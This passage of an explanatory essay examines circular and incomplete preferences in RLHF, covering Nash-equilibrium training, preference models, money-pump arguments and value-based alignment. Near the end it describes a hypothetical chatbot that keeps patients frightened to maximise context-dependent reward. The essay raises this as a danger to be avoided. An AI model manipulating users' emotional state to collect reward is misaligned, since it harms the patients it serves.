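A+ is at least as good as A on both qualities and better on one, so it dominates A. B dominates C in the same way. Neither A+ nor B dominates the other, so both remain in the undominated set, which a single-score fit can't produce. In 1997 Amartya Sen argued that a person with incomplete preferences should choose from this set.

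A chatbot can still give only one answer at a time. It could offer both A+ and B, or ask the patient how much she wants to know. It could also go back to the rater with more information, which would help if the rater hadn't finished forming her preference. Otherwise someone has to set the trade-off. If the hospital gives fullness a weight above one half, A+ ranks higher, and below one half, B does.

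Choosing by weighted score can exclude reasonable compromises. An answer that scores 6 on fullness and 5 on kindness is undominated, but it never has the highest weighted score. At equal weights it gets 5.5, while A+ and B both get 6, and at any other weights it falls further behind one of them. A hospital that wanted this compromise would have to choose it directly from the undominated set.

Developers can also ask raters for more detail than a choice among four labels provides. Drago and colleagues describe methods in which the rater judges each quality separately, and another in which she sees a set of weights and says which option is better under them. These methods reveal more than a single "incomparable" label does, but they are harder for the rater. She may know that she can't rank two answers but be unable to say which she would choose if kindness counted for 40%.

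### "Incomparable" and "not sure"

The four-label model assumes that a rater who answers "incomparable" sees a conflict between qualities. But suppose two answers give different doses of a drug and she doesn't know which dose is right. If "incomparable" is the only suitable button, the model will infer that each answer has some advantage over the other. Both could then stay in the undominated set, even if one is dangerous.

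A separate "not sure" button would avoid this. The developer could send the pairs marked "not sure" to a pharmacist and keep "incomparable" for pairs that the rater understands but can't rank. Raters will sometimes confuse the two, so checking a few of their answers would be sensible. If a rater changes "incomparable" to "better" once she learns the correct dose, she lacked information rather than a preference.

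The distinction matters for groups too. Suppose some members of a hospital's ethics board think policy A is better than policy B, and the others can't rank them. The usual principle of respecting unanimous preferences doesn't apply because not all the members prefer A, but they all deny that B is at least as good as A. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose that the group should deny it too.

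They prove that, under mild conditions, a group that follows this rule can't discard a weighting that every member considers reasonable. If all the members think fullness should have a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, the chair can't settle on 0.4 for convenience, because that would rank pairs that nobody on the board can rank. This supports keeping the range, although a hospital that has to print one leaflet will still need someone to choose.

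### Learning from pairs instead of scores

Ordinary scores can't represent circular preferences, however many labels are collected. Instead, one can learn a function that takes two answers and predicts how often people will prefer the first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) build a training method on such a function in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Swapping the answers must reverse the prediction, so if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 30% of the time. The predictions have no other constraint, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

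Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the work by representing each answer as a list of numbers and calculating all the comparisons from those lists. In its simplest form, each answer is a point on a circle and beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle.

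*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out a weakness of this model. Suppose a fourth answer is better than all three in the cycle. It would have to sit where all three are less than half a turn ahead, but evenly spaced points don't fit in half a circle. Longer lists of numbers make room for it, but for lists of any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. The paper therefore adds an ordinary score to the circular part:

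strength of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + circular part

A clearly better answer can then get a high score while the others still beat one another in a circle. In one test, this raised accuracy on a reward-model benchmark by 1.23%. Such a small gain suggests either that ordinary scores already capture most of what the benchmark measures or that the model isn't yet good at learning circular preferences.

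### A policy that no other policy beats

Without scores, there may be no best answer to train a chatbot towards. Munos and colleagues instead treat training as a game in which two chatbots answer the same question and the one whose answer people prefer wins. They look for a policy, meaning the probability of giving each possible answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both chatbots use such a policy, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own policy.

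Suppose people choose A over B two thirds of the time, and choose B over C and C over A equally often. A chatbot that always gives A will lose two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. Similarly, always giving B loses to A, and always giving C loses to B. But if a chatbot gives each answer a third of the time, no rival can beat it more than half the time. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins half the time when it also gives A, a third of the time when it gives B, and two thirds of the time when it gives C, which averages to one half. The average is the same against a rival that always gives B or C, or any mix of the three.

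Less balanced circles have stranger solutions. The earlier rater picked A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%. A single-score fit puts A first, but the unbeatable policy gives A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. C appears most often because it is the only answer that beats A, although it wins only 45% of its comparisons on average. Favouring C makes sense as a defence against a rival chatbot, but it is hard to see why a patient, who faces no such rival, should usually get C.

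The method handles some incomplete preferences more naturally, such as those of the rater who picks A+ over A 95% of the time but picks B half the time against either one. A preference function can match all three rates, but no set of scores can. The unbeatable mixtures are then those that contain only A+ and B, in any proportion, so the method finds the same undominated set as before.

Munos and colleagues choose among such mixtures by adding a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and they prove that this leaves exactly one equilibrium. If the original chatbot gave each answer equally often and the penalty is small (τ = 0.1), the trained chatbot gives A+ 52% of the time, B 43% and A 4%. A chatbot trained heavily on a single score gave A+ 99.9% of the time.

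This result depends on how the rater makes forced choices. If she picks the kinder answer 60% of the time, B beats both of the others, and without the penalty the only unbeatable policy is to always give B. The preference function learns only how often she chooses each answer, so an "incomparable" button would still be useful for recording whether she has a preference.

### One person's circle or a group's?

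Jim's adviser always picks the nearest building, so she has a ranking each day, but her choices across days form a circle. The majority choices of three people with different rankings can also form a circle, which political scientists call a Condorcet cycle. A preference function trained on these people's pooled choices could learn the same choice rates as it would from one person with truly circular preferences, and it would then lead to the same mixed policy.

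The right response depends on the case. If three patients each have a favourite answer, a chatbot that answers at random gives each patient her favourite only a third of the time. If it knew which patient it was talking to, it could always give her favourite, and the circle would no longer matter. Jim's adviser would just need to know the day of the week. This approach fails only for a person with a stable circular preference, because she has no favourite to find.

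Sometimes one policy has to serve everybody, for instance because the chatbot can't tell its users apart. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed policy reflects the variety of people's preferences better than a single winner. Suppose 32% of people prefer B to A, 34% prefer A to C, and 34% prefer C to B, and each group splits evenly on the other pairs. A gets the highest single score, and heavy training makes the chatbot give only A. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, the chatbot gives only B. The unbeatable mixed policy barely changes, from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 33%, 33% and 34%.

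The people in this example don't have complete rankings. Someone who found C exactly as good as both A and B would have to find A and B equally good, but the first group prefers B to A. So their even splits must reflect missing preferences, or differences too small to notice.

Condorcet cycles are likely to be common when there are many answers. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) cites a result that, under a standard model of varied preferences, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as their number grows, even with only three raters. But a cycle among mediocre answers does no harm if one answer, called the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. The unbeatable policy is then to give that answer every time.

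### What the training methods do in practice

The simplest way to look for an unbeatable policy is self-play, in which a chatbot trains against itself. When preferences are circular, this training can cycle indefinitely: the chatbot learns to give C because C beats A, then B because B beats C, then A again. Munos and colleagues therefore use an opponent that blends the current chatbot with the original one, and prove that in a simplified setting the training converges to the equilibrium.

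Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text against different opponents, then had Google's PaLM 2 compare the summaries with those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. The model trained against the best blend of itself and the original model won 60% of comparisons, while one trained purely against itself won 49% and one trained only against the original won 15%. The researchers warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model.

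Later methods need less computation, but reducing it can remove the advantage that motivated them. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one of the best known, Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a stronger model adds one, and an AI judge scores them all. The chatbot then trains on pairs of answers whose scores are far apart.

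Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

These gains are poor evidence that the method handles circular preferences. An AI judge that scores each answer always produces a ranking, so the chatbot's training data never contains a circle among those answers. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical version. They also found that removing the stronger model's answers made the results worse, so some of the improvement may come from learning to imitate that model. The stronger model, GPT-4o, also judged the answers during training and the final results, and AI judges tend to favour models trained on their own output.

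Methods that assume transitive preferences can reach similar figures. Tsai and colleagues cite one, SimPO, which brought a similar Llama model to 44.7% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, though against a different opponent.

*S-SPPO* (2026) describes another problem with self-play. As a chatbot improves, it may write two answers that mean almost the same thing, and a judge may still confidently pick one as better. The chatbot then learns from a preference that nobody has, and its answers get worse. The paper proposes treating such pairs as ties. A similar problem arises when people are forced to choose between options they like almost equally, so a method designed to avoid false rankings still needs a way to record that neither answer is preferred.

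### Could someone exploit these preferences?

Even if a method can represent a circular preference, it may not be wise to act on one. The classic objection is the money pump. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for a dollar, then B for another dollar, then A for a third. She accepts each offer because she prefers what she is getting. She ends up with A again and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

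Nobody sells medical answers this way, but a patient with circular preferences could similarly lose time. If she keeps pressing a button for a better answer, and the chatbot always gives her one she prefers to the last, she may cycle through the same answers until she gives up.

The argument is weaker against incomplete preferences. The student who couldn't rank law against music could also lose money through a series of swaps, but her preferences only allow those swaps, whereas the person with circular preferences prefers every swap she makes.

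*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. The student may still swap the better-paid legal job for music. If someone then offers her the ordinary legal job, she refuses because it is worse than the job she gave up. She keeps music, which she never considered worse than either job. Petersen later formalized this as a rule and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

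The same rule would also stop the trader, but it would require the person with circular preferences to act against one of them. After swapping A for C, she would refuse B because it is worse than A, and so keep C even though she prefers B. The student can follow the rule without going against any of her preferences.

Defenders of completeness can object that the rule makes choices depend on the past. Two students with identical preferences might both have an offer in music and be considering the ordinary legal job, but only the one who had given up the better-paid job would have to refuse the ordinary one. Johan Gustafsson, who gives the most extensive version of the money-pump argument, holds that a rational choice should depend only on what is still available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues instead that the rule's success is a reason to doubt this principle.

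The rule's defenders seem to have the stronger case, because remembering what one gave up is an ordinary way to avoid a bad deal. Many decision theorists also accept a weaker standard than completeness, which requires only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without creating a contradiction. The student could fill hers by ranking music above both jobs or below both. Circular preferences fail this standard because adding more preferences can't remove the contradiction they already contain.

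### Repairing preferences before learning from them

Circular preferences are hard to act on, so a developer might prefer to remove them first. When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's choice, as some developers already do. They prove that a reward model trained on these labels gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, if one exists.

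In the earlier example where A's advantages were hard to notice, an ordinary fit put B first, although most choices favoured A over both B and C. After majority voting, A wins both comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues argue that having only one label for each pair, as many datasets do, already has much the same effect, which may be one reason RLHF works as well as it does.

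However, majority voting cannot resolve a true circle, in which each of the three answers wins once and all score equally. It also treats a vote of 51 to 49 like one of 99 to 1, so a developer can no longer see which preferences were doubtful. And it can leave out the minority's interests, as with the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

When one person's preferences are circular, the best repair is to show her the conflicting choices. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study often changed such choices. If a rater sees that three of her choices form a circle and withdraws one, the developer can use the ranking that remains. It would be sensible to ask her again later, because withdrawing either of the other two would have left a different ranking.

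If someone still holds circular preferences after seeing that they are circular, a developer who breaks the circle is choosing for her. This may be unavoidable when the chatbot has to act, but it is a policy decision, not a measurement of what she wants. If all the answers in the circle are acceptable, giving a mixture of them is a reasonable way to avoid favouring one. If the choice matters a great deal, it would be better to let her decide each time, even if her choices never become consistent.

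### Aiming at something other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the assumption, shared by the repairs and the new training methods, that an AI system should aim to satisfy people's preferences. In the paper, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, so a choice of one answer over another leaves out why the person made it.

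One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides. In the second stage she may find no way to weigh them, for example if she has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If an AI system treated one of these as the better outcome, it might steer her towards it before she had formed a preference.

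The paper accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For a general assistant, it proposes standards that suit the assistant's role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A hospital following this approach would ask what a good medical adviser owes a patient, rather than which of three answers raters prefer. The people it consulted might agree that an adviser must mention every serious risk, must not frighten patients needlessly, and should ask them how much detail they want. A rater's circular preferences among the three answers would then matter less, because all three might meet the standard, or none might.

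The paper also identifies a danger in making rewards depend on context, which otherwise looks like a good way to handle preferences that change. Suppose a chatbot earns higher rewards for comforting frightened patients than for informing calm ones. If it tries to maximise its total reward over time, it has a reason to keep patients frightened. Following Thornley's work on AI systems that don't resist being shut down, the paper proposes giving the AI system itself incomplete preferences. It would rank outcomes within each context but have no preference between contexts, so it would have no reason to move a patient from one to another. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

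Replacing preferences with standards doesn't remove the need to ask people questions. Someone still has to judge whether an answer frightens a patient needlessly, and those judgments can also change with wording, order and mood. The people negotiating the standards may be unable to decide whether completeness or kindness matters more, and a vote among them can produce a Condorcet cycle. But a standard can require a chatbot to ask the patient when values conflict, whereas a single score settles the conflict in advance. Standards also leave narrower questions for raters, who are more likely to have a settled opinion on whether an answer leaves out a serious risk than on which of two very different answers is better overall.
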